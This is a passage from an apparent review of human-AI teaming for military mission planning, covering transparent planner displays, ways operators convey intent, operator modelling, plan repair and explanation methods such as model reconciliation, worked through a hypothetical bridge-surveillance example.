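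Their conclusion that transparency increased workload has a similar problem. According to their own averages, pilots using the transparent display handled the four jobs together more efficiently and monitored the warning lights better, while the pilots' workload ratings barely differed.

The finding about handovers is more reliable. Pilots had better comprehension when they controlled the handovers, whichever display they used. Part of this advantage may come from a question about which jobs the software had recently taken over, which is easier to answer after approving each change. But pilots did slightly worse on questions about the immediate state of the display when they controlled the handovers. Designers of AI planners face a similar choice between having the operator approve each change of plan and letting the planner make small changes automatically.

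### What an average can hide

Reviews of research on transparency are mostly favourable. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites three reviews from 2020 to 2023 as evidence that transparency can accompany more accurate use of automation without adding time or workload. It adds that studies of experienced operators in more realistic settings, including nuclear plant control and ship navigation, have also generally found better performance with transparency. Bhaskara's 2017 review was more cautious than these later ones.

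"More accurate use", however, can mean accepting more good plans or rejecting more bad ones. When advice is right 75% of the time, accepting one more percentage point of the good plans raises overall accuracy three times as much as rejecting one more percentage point of the bad ones. Overall accuracy can therefore rise while just as many bad plans go ahead. RoboLeader's stated reasons and the Western Australian bar charts would both count as evidence for transparency, but only the reasons helped people stop bad plans.

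The displays also have little in common. A one-line reason for a detour, a chart of fuel calculations and a panel of workload thresholds are all forms of transparency, so an average across them gives a designer little guidance about any one. When the operator's main responsibility is to stop bad plans, the most useful figure in these studies is the share of wrong recommendations that people caught.

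### Explaining before and after the mission

If operators have too little time to check explanations during a mission, designers could move some of them to the briefing and debriefing. Vogl and colleagues similarly propose giving some explanations before the mission. They would keep the display opaque in demanding phases and save fuller explanations for training, rehearsal, quieter periods or moments when the pilot asks for them.

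The experiment did not test the proposal. Each pilot had the panel either for a whole ten-minute session or not at all, and the experiment did not compare giving explanations in advance with giving them on request. The proposal also rests partly on conclusions about workload and projection that the experiment's averages contradict.

The other experiments indirectly offer some support for briefing the operator before a mission. In the flight-planning study, seeing an early answer influenced how people assessed the problem, and in the Western Australian study, the charts did not help people catch more mistakes when they had 25 seconds to decide. A briefing would let the operator study the planner's priorities and weaknesses while no plan is waiting for approval. Before the bridge mission, for example, the operator could learn that the planner treats weather forecasts as certain and receives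 no reports about nearby patrols. That would help the operator see which recommendations need a closer look.

There is even less evidence about debriefing. In the 2024 experiment, participants received a very basic debriefing after every mission, which told them whether the Recommender and their own decision had been right. They still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations. Everyone received this feedback, so the experiment did not test whether it helped. A fuller debriefing might also explain what the software had overlooked.

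A briefing cannot cover reasons that arise later, such as an unexpected headwind that cuts short an aircraft's time over the bridge. When that happens, the operator still needs a short message with a reason they can check against other information. The RoboLeader results are a reason to be careful about adding raw details to this message. "The aircraft may have to leave ten minutes early" would probably be more useful than "The wind data are an hour old", which leaves the operator to guess the effect on the mission.

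## How the operator conveys intent, and what the planner knows of the operator

The planner in Mercado and colleagues' experiment might have made fewer wrong recommendations if it had received the commander's intent. In *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, Holder, Huang and colleagues note that far fewer studies have examined what passes from the person to the software than what the software shows the person.

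### Order, plan and intent

On the bridge mission, "send Robot 1 to the bridge" is an order. A plan adds the steps: Robot 1 leaves at 13:30, follows the river track and arrives at 14:00. The intent is the result those steps should achieve, such as giving a nearby patrol ten minutes' warning of any vehicle that crosses, without revealing that anyone is watching.

The U.S. Army's command and control manual, *ADP 6-0* (2019), defines an order as a communication that conveys instructions from superiors to subordinates. It defines the commander's intent as a clear and concise expression of an operation's purpose and desired end state. The intent should fit in a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember. Barnes and colleagues point out that the dictionary meaning of "intent" includes a plan, while the military term covers only the overall objective. That objective often involves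 a trade-off, such as taking a position in the shortest time with the least loss of life.

A plan can fail when one of its assumptions turns out to be false, but its purpose usually still holds. If the river floods the track, a subordinate who knows only the plan must attempt the crossing or wait for new instructions. A subordinate who also knows the intent can send an aircraft instead, and can work out that it should fly too high to be heard.

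Under the U.S. Army manual, subordinates follow the plan until they realise that it no longer suits the situation. Before departing from it, they consider whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation, and whether the new action serves the higher commander's intent. They contact the commander first if there is time. If they cannot, or if an opportunity is about to pass, they "must depart from their orders".

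The manual's historical example is a letter that Ulysses Grant sent to William Sherman in April 1864. Grant asked Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's army and damage the enemy's war resources, but let him choose the method. Sherman replied with a plan, and added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general, Nathaniel Banks. The quoted part of Grant's letter does not mention this last task, but it follows from Grant's aim of having all the armies work together.

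Sherman could fill that gap because he and Grant shared a profession. The manual attributes shared understanding to common doctrine and education, which let a short paragraph convey a great deal. An AI planner has only the background that its designers or training supplied, so the same paragraph may convey much less to it. The planner also has less freedom to act than Sherman did. Where the operator has final authority over the plan, the planner uses intent mainly to decide what to propose.

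### Five ways to give a planner intent

An operator can express intent to a planner in several forms, each of which leaves something out:

| Form | Example | What it can express | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Keep the bridge under watch until 16:00 | The result that the operator wants | How much risk, fuel or delay is acceptable |
| Hard constraint | No vehicles north of the river | A limit that no plan may cross | When the limit should give way |
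| Weighted priorities | Timeliness 70%, concealment 30% | How to trade one aim against another | Absolute limits, and any aim without a weight |
| Play | "Air surveillance" at the bridge | A familiar pattern of action, in a few words | Missions that fit no template |
| Free language | "Watch the bridge, but don't let anyone notice" | Almost anything, including reasons and exceptions | Exact limits and trade-offs, unless the operator states them |

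Operators are likely to need a mixture of ways to convey intent. Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich (2026), in *Human System Integration in Future AI-Supported MUM-T Mission Management*, asked German Air Force pilots how they would want to direct a planner for several uncrewed aircraft. The pilots wanted a quick way to enter constraints, such as a new no-fly zone or a rule that half the aircraft must stay within a set distance of the pilot's own. They preferred to adjust a plan at a high level, for instance by changing the acceptable risk or prioritizing the assigned tasks over timing, always within the commander's intent. These are opinions from a workshop with a mock-up, so they do not show how well pilots would perform with such a planner.

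Weights look precise, but their effects can be hard to foresee. Suppose a planner scores each route from 0 to 1 for timeliness and concealment, and combines the scores with a weight *w*:

total = *w* × timeliness + (1 − *w*) × concealment

Suppose a route across open ground scores 0.9 for timeliness and 0.3 for concealment, and a route through the woods scores 0.5 and 0.9. If timeliness has weight *w* and concealment has weight 1 − *w*, the open route wins by 0.72 to 0.62 when *w* is 0.7, but the woods route wins by 0.70 to 0.60 when *w* is 0.5. The choice flips at 0.6, and an operator moving a slider has no reason to suspect that this point matters more than any other. A weighted sum also lets enough speed make up for any amount of exposure. If exposure beyond some level would ruin the mission, the operator needs a hard constraint as well.

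Plays convey more in a single instruction. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) takes the idea from team sports, in which a captain calls a play by name and the other players know their parts. The work was part of a US defence research programme that aimed to let one person control five or more uncrewed combat aircraft.

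Their design depends on a task model that both the operator and the software use. The model is a tree of tasks, with rules about order and alternatives. In their example, a "ground attack" consists of flying in, attacking the target and flying out, and may also include suppressing the enemy's defences with artillery support, a decoy or an auxiliary attack. The software can determine from this tree that the operator must name a target but that the software may choose the route. The operator can name only the target or specify more, for instance by requiring a decoy. The planner then checks whether the instructions are feasible and expands them into a complete plan.

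The tree also limits what the operator can ask for. Designers must decide the lowest level at which a person will want to give instructions. If they stop at "move to position", the operator cannot use the playbook to set a vehicle's speed, even on the rare mission where engine noise matters.

When an operator uses free language, the listener has to supply what the operator leaves unsaid. Barnes and colleagues give the example of telling a robot to put down a glass of water. A person would look for a table and ask only if there was no obvious place, while a machine that took the instruction literally might drop the glass. In 2019 they considered Controlled English, a form of English restricted to one specialised field, a compromise, but warned that it might break down in new situations.

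Language models have since made much broader instructions practical, but trade-offs still have to be settled. If an operator types "get to the bridge quickly but stay out of sight", a language model that turns this into weights for an optimiser has to set values the operator never specified. The operator can correct them only if the display shows them.

*Navigating Team Cognition* proposes keeping the operator's goals in a form that both people and software can consult. Its "Goal Terrain" would be a graphic map of goals and subgoals, showing progress on each and projections of whether it is still feasible. A planner could then look up which larger goal the bridge surveillance serves. The proposal includes an outline of how to test it but no results.

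### From a play to a plan in IMPACT

IMPACT, the research planner for base defence, combines plays with weighted priorities. Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, report that it allowed one operator to manage a dozen simulated vehicles effectively. Descriptions by Barnes and colleagues and by Frost, Ruff and Behymer (2022), in *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*, give the following sequence:

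1. The operator calls a play, such as air surveillance of a building, and sets the priorities.
2. A software agent recommends a vehicle, taking into account its travel time and fuel use.
3. A separate algorithm computes the best route and keeps it out of no-fly zones.
4. The operator compares the candidate plans with those priorities on a display, then chooses one, edits it or changes the priorities.
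5. Once the play is under way, monitoring software follows its progress and alerts the operator if, for example, the vehicle will arrive late.

The comparison in step 4 lets the operator check the input as well as the plans. An operator who meant to put concealment first but sees the planner favouring the fastest route can tell that the priorities are wrong.

A planner's comparison of plans may contain priorities that the operator did not set. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) presents a fighter cockpit display that places the current plan beside the planner's alternatives. It rates each plan for compliance with the mission's objectives and for risk, and combines the two into an expected success rate. In one example, 60% compliance and 80% risk produce a success rate of 40%. Any such formula fixes how much risk an objective is worth,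 which is a matter of the operator's intent. A pilot who looks only at the success rate accepts the designers' weighting, but the display also shows the compliance and risk ratings.

IMPACT operators can also choose how much to specify. Calhoun, Bartik and colleagues (2021), in *Enabling human-autonomy teaming with multi-unmanned vehicle control interfaces*, describe a range from manual control to full autonomy, with operators able to choose different levels for different vehicles and tasks. But they call for research on better two-way communication for more complex missions. According to Barnes and colleagues, the hardest part of the project was joining its separate reasoning programs so the operator could deal with them as one system.

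### What the planner can track about the operator

A planner that also has information about the operator can decide when to interrupt, what to explain and which jobs to offer to take over. The operator's role is the easiest thing to track because the system can record it. A later interface for IMPACT, the Task Manager, lists each task's priority, its progress and who is responsible for it. In a study reported by Frost and colleagues, 24 participants used it, half with a human teammate and half with an autonomous one. The participants rated it 4.42 out of 5 for making their next steps clear, but wanted to see the division of work at a glance.

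Software can estimate workload from the tasks in progress, as it did in Vogl and colleagues' experiment. Holder and colleagues suggest that physiological sensors could also give software more information about a person's state and limits.

The planner cannot easily determine what the operator has noticed or knows. An eye tracker can record that the operator looked at a flood warning, but not whether the operator connected it with Robot 1's route. Even a complete log of what the display has shown omits anything the operator learned from other people. The planner may therefore repeat what the operator already knows, or fail to mention something the operator has missed.

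The operator's likely next action depends on all of these. If the planner can predict that the operator is about to approve the river track, it can show the flood warning first. Holder and colleagues write that software agents are worse than people at identifying when someone needs information they have not asked for.

Designers also have to choose whose behaviour to model. The National Academies committee lists three possibilities: the individual, the role, or any human user. A model of one operator could be more accurate, but it would need data on that person and might make the planner's predictions wrong when someone else takes over the shift. A model of the role would still apply after a shift change, but it would leave out an individual operator's unusual habits, such as always checking the weather first.

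### The theory-of-mind objection

People can work together without spelling everything out partly because they have a theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and feelings to themselves and others. Barnes and colleagues argue that software agents lack this ability, which still makes them difficult to work with unless both sides exchange information explicitly.

In the flooded track example, suppose the planner has the flood report and the operator does not. A human colleague who saw the operator choose that route would realise that the operator believed it was dry, and would speak up. To do the same, a planner needs separate records of the state of the track and of what the operator believes about it. If it has only the first, the operator's choice looks like a preference for a bad route.

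The reply is that software can keep the second record without thinking like a person. Barnes and colleagues cite PsychSim, which David Pynadath and Stacy Marsella developed in 2005. In its simulation of a school, software agents representing a teacher, students and a bully chose how to behave based on the attributes they assigned to themselves and one another.

Wang and colleagues later used PsychSim in a simulated robot that made recommendations during a reconnaissance mission. They combined it with a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for choosing actions when some facts, such as a partner's goals, are hidden. The software assigns probabilities to the possible situations, updates them as observations arrive and selects the action with the best expected result.

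Participants trusted the robot even when it was sometimes unreliable, provided that it could explain its suggestions. Barnes and colleagues take this as a sign that even an imperfect shared model is better than an opaque agent. The result supports the reply less than it seems to, because it concerns how people responded to explanations, not whether the robot was right about what they believed or wanted. The school simulation does not settle that question either, because its agents were modelling other software.

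PsychSim shows that a program can represent a partner's goals and use them to choose its actions, but not how accurately a planner can do this for a real operator. Barnes and colleagues maintained their objection after describing the reply.

Their report predates current language models, which are far better at interpreting what people write. But a written puzzle about someone's beliefs usually states who saw what, while a planner on a mission has to work this out from partial records. A more relevant test would withhold the flood report from the operator and check whether the planner noticed that the operator didn't know about the flood and mentioned it in time.

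A planner can avoid some of the difficulty of inferring an operator's intent by asking. If the operator says that concealment comes first, the planner does not have to infer it. Barnes and colleagues cite team researcher Nancy Cooke's argument that efficient teamwork depends more on good interaction than on extensive shared knowledge.

### When the planner's model of the operator is wrong

A planner that infers intent can become confident in a mistake. Suppose it considers two possible priorities, concealment and speed, and starts by treating them as equally likely. It assumes that an operator who cares most about concealment would reject an exposed route 90% of the time, and that one who cares most about speed would reject it 30% of the time. The operator rejects an exposed route. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the priority is concealment becomes:

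(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

After a second rejection, it rises to 0.90. But the operator rejected both routes because of a radio message about a roadblock, and still wants the fastest way through. Although the planner's arithmetic is correct, its model cannot represent the real reason, so each rejection strengthens the wrong conclusion.

Better information about the operator would require closer monitoring. Estimating workload from the task list requires nothing extra from the operator, but tracking gaze or heart rate requires the operator to wear sensors or sit in front of them. Operators may worry that superiors will use the data to judge them, and so may behave differently, which would make the data less useful.

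The operator may also fail to notice that the planner has adapted. In the example, the planner may stop proposing exposed routes once it has settled on concealment. The operator then sees two slow plans and may conclude that no fast one exists. The National Academies committee asks how best to help people understand such changes in an AI system's behaviour, and how to maintain two-way communication about its assessments of them. Giving the operator control over such changes may also help, as it seemed to help the pilots Vogl and colleagues studied.

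As a precaution, the planner could show an inferred priority as a setting that the operator can change. Next to the two slow plans, the display could read "Concealment first, based on two rejected routes." An operator who had rejected those routes because of a roadblock would see the error at once.

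## Revising a plan together as events change

An operator's priorities and a planner's map can both be right when a mission starts and out of date an hour later. Often the operator and the planner have detected different changes that don't seem important separately. Someone has to combine this information, and the operator then has to understand the new plan quickly enough to approve or correct it.

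### The dynamic SAT model

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes a dynamic version of the SAT model, in which a change in the planner's plan, reasoning or predictions spreads to the other two.

Some changes start with the plan, because choosing a plan determines which constraints matter and which outcomes are possible. A change in the reasoning then leads to new predictions. In the article's example, a self-driving vehicle has to visit a tree and a sign. Once it chooses the tree as its first stop, its software evaluates the ground on the way there and predicts reaching the tree but not the sign. If something blocks the way, the prediction changes.

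Other changes start when a prediction turns out to be wrong. By the time the vehicle reaches the tree, it has a record of the ground and of how well it can move across it. It uses this record to choose a route to the sign that avoids the earlier obstruction, but gets stuck in mud on the new route. Its position no longer matches the prediction, which triggers replanning. The vehicle's new goal is to get out of the mud, which brings new constraints and predictions.

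Failed predictions are a practical trigger for revising a plan because software can continuously compare positions with a schedule. But they reveal only the kinds of events that the planner makes predictions about. For example, if a patrol begins to rely on early warning from the bridge, watching the bridge becomes more urgent, but no prediction fails because every vehicle is still where the planner expected it to be.

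The operator can deal with such cases through what the article calls a "privileged loop" into the planner's decisions. At any time, the operator can change the plan, question the planner's reasoning or add information about the likely outcome. On the bridge mission, the operator could send Aircraft 2 to the bridge, tell the planner that concealment matters less than before, or warn it that a flooded track will delay Robot 1. The planner then works out how the change affects the rest of the plan.

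Barnes and colleagues expect most of these cycles to bring only minor adjustments, with rapid changes when something unforeseen happens. Their model is conceptual and does not specify how large a mismatch should trigger a new plan or which changes the planner should report.

### A late robot and a new priority

The planner and the operator need each other's information, as hypothetical scores for the bridge mission illustrate. The planner scores two ways of watching the bridge from 0 to 1 on three criteria, then takes a weighted sum of the scores for each.

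| | Timeliness | Concealment | Endurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Aircraft | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Weight at the start | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The robot's total is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.79. The aircraft's is 0.56, so the planner recommends the robot.

The planner then receives a position report showing that the robot is late, which lowers its timeliness score to 0.1. Meanwhile, the operator hears over the radio that the patrol needs early warning. This means the planner's weights should now be 0.4 for timeliness, 0.35 for concealment and 0.25 for endurance.

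| Changes taken into account | Robot | Aircraft | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.79 | 0.56 | Robot |
| The delay only (planner) | 0.71 | 0.56 | Robot |
| The urgency only (operator) | 0.715 | 0.65 | Robot |
| Both | 0.555 | 0.65 | Aircraft |

Neither the operator nor the planner could have found the better plan alone. With the original weights, the robot would rank first however late it was, because its total score would be 0.69 even with a timeliness score of zero. The operator believes the robot is on time, so they also have good reason to keep it.

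The two changes also reinforce each other. The robot starts with a lead of 0.23. The delay alone reduces it by 0.08, and the urgency alone by 0.165. But the urgency doubles the weight on timeliness, which also doubles the effect of the delay to 0.16, so with both changes the aircraft leads by 0.095.

A planner that reports only changes in its recommendation would fail here, because it would not mention the delay while the robot is still the better choice. The operator might not mention the urgency for the same reason. A safer approach is for the planner to report any event that removes much of the leading plan's advantage, along with what would reverse the choice: "Robot 1 is 25 minutes late. It is still the better choice, but Aircraft 2 would be better if timeliness counted for more than a third." (This assumes that the other two weights shrink in proportion.) The operator can see that this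 condition now holds without knowing the scores.

In Barnes and colleagues' other option, the operator suggests the aircraft and the planner assesses it. With the old weights, the planner would report that the aircraft scores 0.56 against the robot's 0.71, largely because concealment counts for half of the total. This could also show the operator that the weights were out of date.

### How much of the old plan to keep

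A planner can adapt the old plan or start from scratch. In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) compared the two approaches and argued that a new plan should stay close to the one it replaces. One way to measure the difference is to count the actions that appear in only one of the two plans.

Suppose the old plan had four actions: Robot 1 drives to the bridge, Robot 1 watches the bridge, Aircraft 1 patrols the east gate, and Aircraft 2 waits at the north fence. A repaired plan might change only the last action, sending Aircraft 2 to watch the bridge until the robot arrives. This removes one action and adds another, so the distance is 2. A plan made from scratch might also send Robot 1 to the east gate and Aircraft 1 to the north fence. If it replaced all four actions with four new ones, the distance would be 8, and the operator would have to learn a new job for every vehicle.

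Fox and colleagues found that repairing a plan produced more stable plans than replanning from scratch, and could be more efficient. According to Tewari's *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026), repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions in one set of their test problems, compared with 66.0% for replanning.

Starting from the old plan can preserve more of it than planning from scratch, but the advantage depends on what has changed. In *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (2026), a travel planner that started from the old itinerary kept 81% of it after an attraction closed, compared with 35% when it started from scratch. Another comparison found almost no difference, 68% against 67%, and even a method that searched for the most stable plan among those of nearly the best quality kept only 70%.

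Tewari treats the choice as a trade-off. Leaving aside the option of abandoning the goal, repair is better when

(*c*ₙ − *c*ᵣ) + *σ*(*D*ₙ − *D*ᵣ) > *Δ*

Here *c*ₙ and *c*ᵣ are the computational effort needed to produce a new plan and a repaired one, and *D*ₙ and *D*ᵣ are their distances from the old plan. *Δ* is how much worse the repaired plan is at achieving the goal, and *σ* is the burden that each unit of distance places on people or systems that rely on the old plan. As planning software gets faster, the first term approaches zero. Tewari shows that if replanning takes no effort, the only reason to keep an old plan is that others depend on it.

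An operator who has learned the plan is one of those others. Suppose the new bridge plan scores 0.06 higher than the repaired one, and their distances are 8 and 2, respectively. If there is no penalty for computing, the repaired plan is better when the penalty per unit of distance is more than 0.01. Tewari leaves the value of *σ* to the designer and tested the theory with computer simulations, not with people, so the work does not establish how much a changed action burdens an operator.

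The theory also shows how a plan's structure affects later revisions. If six actions form a chain, with each depending on the one before, a failure in one of them, chosen at random, means rechecking an average of 3.5 actions, including the one that failed. If they form three separate pairs, the average is 1.5. An operator who expects trouble might therefore prefer a plan with independent parts, even if it scores slightly lower.

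Counting changed actions can mislead, because one change may matter more than several others. Sending Aircraft 2 to the bridge changes few actions, but it replaces a hidden observer with one that people on the ground can hear. It could also break a commitment to another unit. *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (2014) contrasts staying close to the old plan with keeping the commitments that others rely on.

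Tewari's theory includes a "patch debt", which grows with each repair until it is better to start again. An operator's understanding of the plan can similarly fall further behind with each repair they miss. If the planner makes four repairs and the operator misses the first three, a message describing only the latest will not be enough. The planner should compare the new plan with the last one the operator reviewed.

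### Why this plan and not that one

An operator who sees the planner switch from the robot to the aircraft is likely to ask why it chose one over the other. An answer that compares the two is a contrastive explanation. With both changes included, the aircraft gains 0.32 over the robot on timeliness and loses 0.225 on concealment and endurance combined. The operator may also want to know why the answer differs from the one ten minutes ago, and to explain that, the planner has to mention both the delay and the new weights.

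*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats an operator's question, such as "Why not use the robot?", as an extra constraint. The planner looks for a plan that uses the robot, and the operator can compare it with the original. The comparison might show that the robot would stay hidden but leave the bridge unwatched for another 25 minutes. The operator can then choose either plan.

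Sometimes the alternative is impossible because the operator's goals conflict. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues explain these conflicts with two kinds of sets in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026). A minimal unsolvable subset is a group of goals that no plan can achieve together, though dropping any one of them resolves the conflict. A minimal correction set is a group of goals the operator could drop, with none dropped unnecessarily, so that a plan can achieve all the rest.

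Suppose the operator wants to watch the bridge from 14:00, stay hidden and keep Aircraft 2 in reserve. The robot is late, so only Aircraft 2 can reach the bridge in time, and people nearby would hear it. Watching from 14:00 therefore conflicts with each of the other two goals. The operator can give up either the 14:00 start or both of the other goals. Presenting these options is more useful than reporting that no plan exists, because it lets the person with authority over the mission choose what to sacrifice.

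Fouilhé and colleagues tested these explanations with 131 people planning a family's afternoon. Participants had 15 minutes to choose among 19 goals, many of which conflicted. Only the participant could see how many points each goal was worth, so the planner could identify conflicts but not which goals mattered most. About half of the participants chose from a fixed list of questions and received answers built from templates. The others could also type questions, and a language model turned the formal explanations into ordinary language.

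The two groups scored about the same, averaging 20.8 points out of 27 with the language model and 20.5 with the templates. People who used the language model rated the explanations as more helpful. Those who asked it more questions also tended to score higher, but they may have put more effort into the task. The study had no group without explanations, although Fouilhé and colleagues cite an earlier study in which explanations of goal conflicts worked better than none.

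### Correcting the operator's model

An explanation can also fill a gap in the operator's knowledge. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) proposed finding the smallest set of corrections to the person's model that would make the planner's choice look best to them. They called this model reconciliation. A model includes the starting situation, the goals, and each action's requirements, effects and cost.

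Let *π* be the planner's chosen plan, *E* a set of corrections and *M′* the operator's model after those corrections. *C*(*π*, *M′*) is the cost of the plan according to that model. The problem is to

minimise |*E*|, subject to *C*(*π*, *M′*) ≤ *C*(*ρ*, *M′*) for every possible plan *ρ*

The software searches for corrections to the operator's model, adding one at a time until the chosen plan is optimal in the corrected model. Every correction must agree with the planner's own model.

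One example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may fall over. A person who doesn't know this will think tucking the arm is a waste of time. The person's model lacks three facts: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a crouch, and tucking the arm also lowers the robot's body. The first fact alone is enough to justify the plan.

In the bridge mission, suppose the operator and planner both now use the new weights, and the planner recommends the aircraft. The operator still believes the scores in the original table and doesn't know that the robot is late, that a headwind has cut the aircraft's timeliness from 0.9 to 0.6, and that failing light has raised the aircraft's concealment from 0.4 to 0.8. The best plan is now the one with the highest score rather than the lowest cost.

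| What the planner tells the operator | Robot | Aircraft | Does the aircraft look better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.715 | 0.65 | No |
| Headwind and failing light | 0.715 | 0.67 | No |
| Robot's delay | 0.555 | 0.65 | Yes |
| Failing light | 0.715 | 0.79 | Yes |
| Robot's delay and headwind | 0.555 | 0.53 | No |
| Robot's delay and failing light | 0.555 | 0.79 | Yes |
| All three | 0.555 | 0.67 | Yes |

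Giving the operator every fact would work, but on a real mission the list could be very long. Reporting only the facts about the chosen plan, in this case the headwind and the failing light, would leave out the main problem with the robot.

Either the delay or the failing light would be enough of an explanation by itself. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that there can be several smallest explanations, and that users value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory. Citing the delay would probably be more useful to this operator because the delay may affect the robot's other jobs.

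The smallest explanation can also stop working during a mission. An operator who has heard only about the delay will accept the aircraft, but if they later learn of the headwind, the robot will look better again. Telling the operator about both the delay and the failing light prevents this, because the aircraft then remains the better choice with or without the headwind. Chakraborti and colleagues call such an explanation monotonic, meaning that the remaining differences between the two models cannot overturn it. When a mission is changing, the extra sentence may be worth the operator's time. But a monotonic explanation is secure only against facts already in the planner's model, and new events could still change which plan is best.

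### How people used the corrections

A year later, the same group tested these ideas in a simulated search and rescue mission (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study*). They first asked 22 people to play the robot and explain its routes to a teammate with an inaccurate map. The twelve who could explain as much as they liked usually corrected every difference between the maps. The other ten had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations matched the smallest set of corrections that the algorithm would choose. Participants were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and some added notes comparing the costs of different routes.

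In the second study, 27 people played the commander. They saw a route on their own map, which might be outdated, and had to decide whether it was the best route or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who asked for explanations usually answered correctly, and could generally tell when an explanation showed only that a route would work. Chakraborti and colleagues did not compare them with people who had no access to explanations, so the study does not show how much the explanations improved their answers.

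A planner can avoid some explaining by choosing a plan that the operator already expects. *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) weighs the effort of explaining against the cost of such a plan. In the commander study, the robot's own best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed about 2.5 corrections, while routes that looked best on the commander's map needed none but had a cost of 16. That would be a large increase in route cost to avoid two or three short messages.

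Participants requested explanations for about a third of the routes that already looked best on their maps. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of checking a route. Their method assumes that a person with the right facts will find the best plan as reliably as the software, but an operator managing six vehicles may have all the facts and still need help comparing the options.

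### When the operator is right

Model reconciliation treats the planner's model as the standard, even when that model is wrong. Suppose the operator knows about the delay and the urgency, but the planner still has the old weights, so the operator wants the aircraft and the planner recommends the robot. To make its plan look best to the operator, the planner would have to persuade the operator to adopt the old weights. If the operator did, the two would agree on the wrong plan.

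The same explanation can expose the error if the planner presents it as an assumption. "Timeliness counts for 20%" sounds like a fact about the mission, so the planner could instead say "This plan assumes that timeliness counts for 20%" to show the operator that the figure can be changed. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that a person might respond to an explanation by negotiating a change to the robot's model, but their method does not determine who is right.

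When the operator is right, the correction has to go into the planner's model, and the planner has to compute a new plan. A reasonable rule would let the operator decide questions of intent, such as the weights, and settle questions of fact by the quality and age of the evidence. For example, the planner may have the best data on a robot's position, but a soldier's recent report of a flooded track should probably override an old map.

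Neither 2018 study tested this situation, because the robot's map was always the accurate one. The RoboLeader experiment came closer. Participants could learn from their commander that one of the agent's reasons was out of date, but they could only reject the agent's suggestion, not correct its information.

Being able to change a plan may also matter more to people than seeing it. In *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 35 people used a language model to plan kitchen tasks for a pair of robot arms. Each person tried an interface that hid the robot's plan, one that showed its main steps, and a full version that also let them edit the plan and step through it in simulation. Showing the plan alone did not make people feel more in control or find the robot more transparent. The full version did both, but people found it more demanding to use than the version that only showed the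 plan. These results are ratings, so they do not show whether people caught more mistakes.

In an earlier experiment, *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (2025), ten people used ordinary language to extend a robot's plan from cleaning part of a tray to cleaning all of it. In this study, as in Fouilhé's and Schroder's, people improved a plan for a fixed task. None of the three tested a pair whose plan became outdated because of events that each side only partly knew about. A more direct test would repeat the bridge case, telling only the planner about the delay and only the operator about the urgency, and count how often the pair switched to the aircraft.

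### Replanning without the operator

Waiting for the operator could sometimes be worse than choosing an imperfect plan. Barnes and colleagues write that "rapid responses to emergencies are probably best automated", and give collision avoidance as an example. A driver who suddenly has to take over from a self-driving car may react too slowly or do the wrong thing. Barnes and colleagues would leave slower decisions, such as how to avoid a traffic jam, under human supervision.

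An operator can set limits in advance on what the planner may change without asking. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) gives the example of a fictional uncrewed vehicle evacuating a wounded soldier. The vehicle makes one detour without asking, because the extra 2–3% of travel time is within the commander's limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the alternative routes would add 7%, which is over the limit. The vehicle reports that it is in a communications dead zone and is acting immediately. The commander therefore also has to decide beforehand what the vehicle should do when it needs permission and cannot get it.

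Where contact is possible, asking is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *W*

where *p* is the chance that the operator knows something that would change the plan, *L* is the loss from following the wrong plan, and *W* is the cost of waiting for an answer. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the operator would change the bridge plan, and the wrong choice would leave the bridge unwatched for 25 minutes. The expected loss is 2.5 minutes of cover, so the planner should ask if an answer would cost only one. If Robot 1 is about to hit a truck, it should brake.

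*p* is hard to estimate. A planner that treats its weights as certain would assign no value to asking about the late robot, because no delay could change its choice under those weights. That calculation leaves out the urgency, which the planner has no information about. Designers should therefore make the planner allow for the possibility that the operator's priorities have changed, especially if the operator set them long ago.

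Greater independence can also make a planner harder to work with. In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) paired each of 24 students with a software agent to collect coloured blocks from nine rooms in a set order. The student and agent could not see each other, and each could see only the blocks in its current room. At the lowest of four levels of autonomy, the student directed every step. At the third, the student told the agent which colour to find or deliver, and at the fourth, the agent did everything without further instructions.

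Students found the agent less demanding as its autonomy increased, but they became less aware of what it was doing and would do next. At the highest level, the student and the agent more often held blocks of the same colour, which wasted effort, and the agent blocked the student's way into rooms far more often. Fifteen students thought the team performed best at the third level, and only four chose the fourth.

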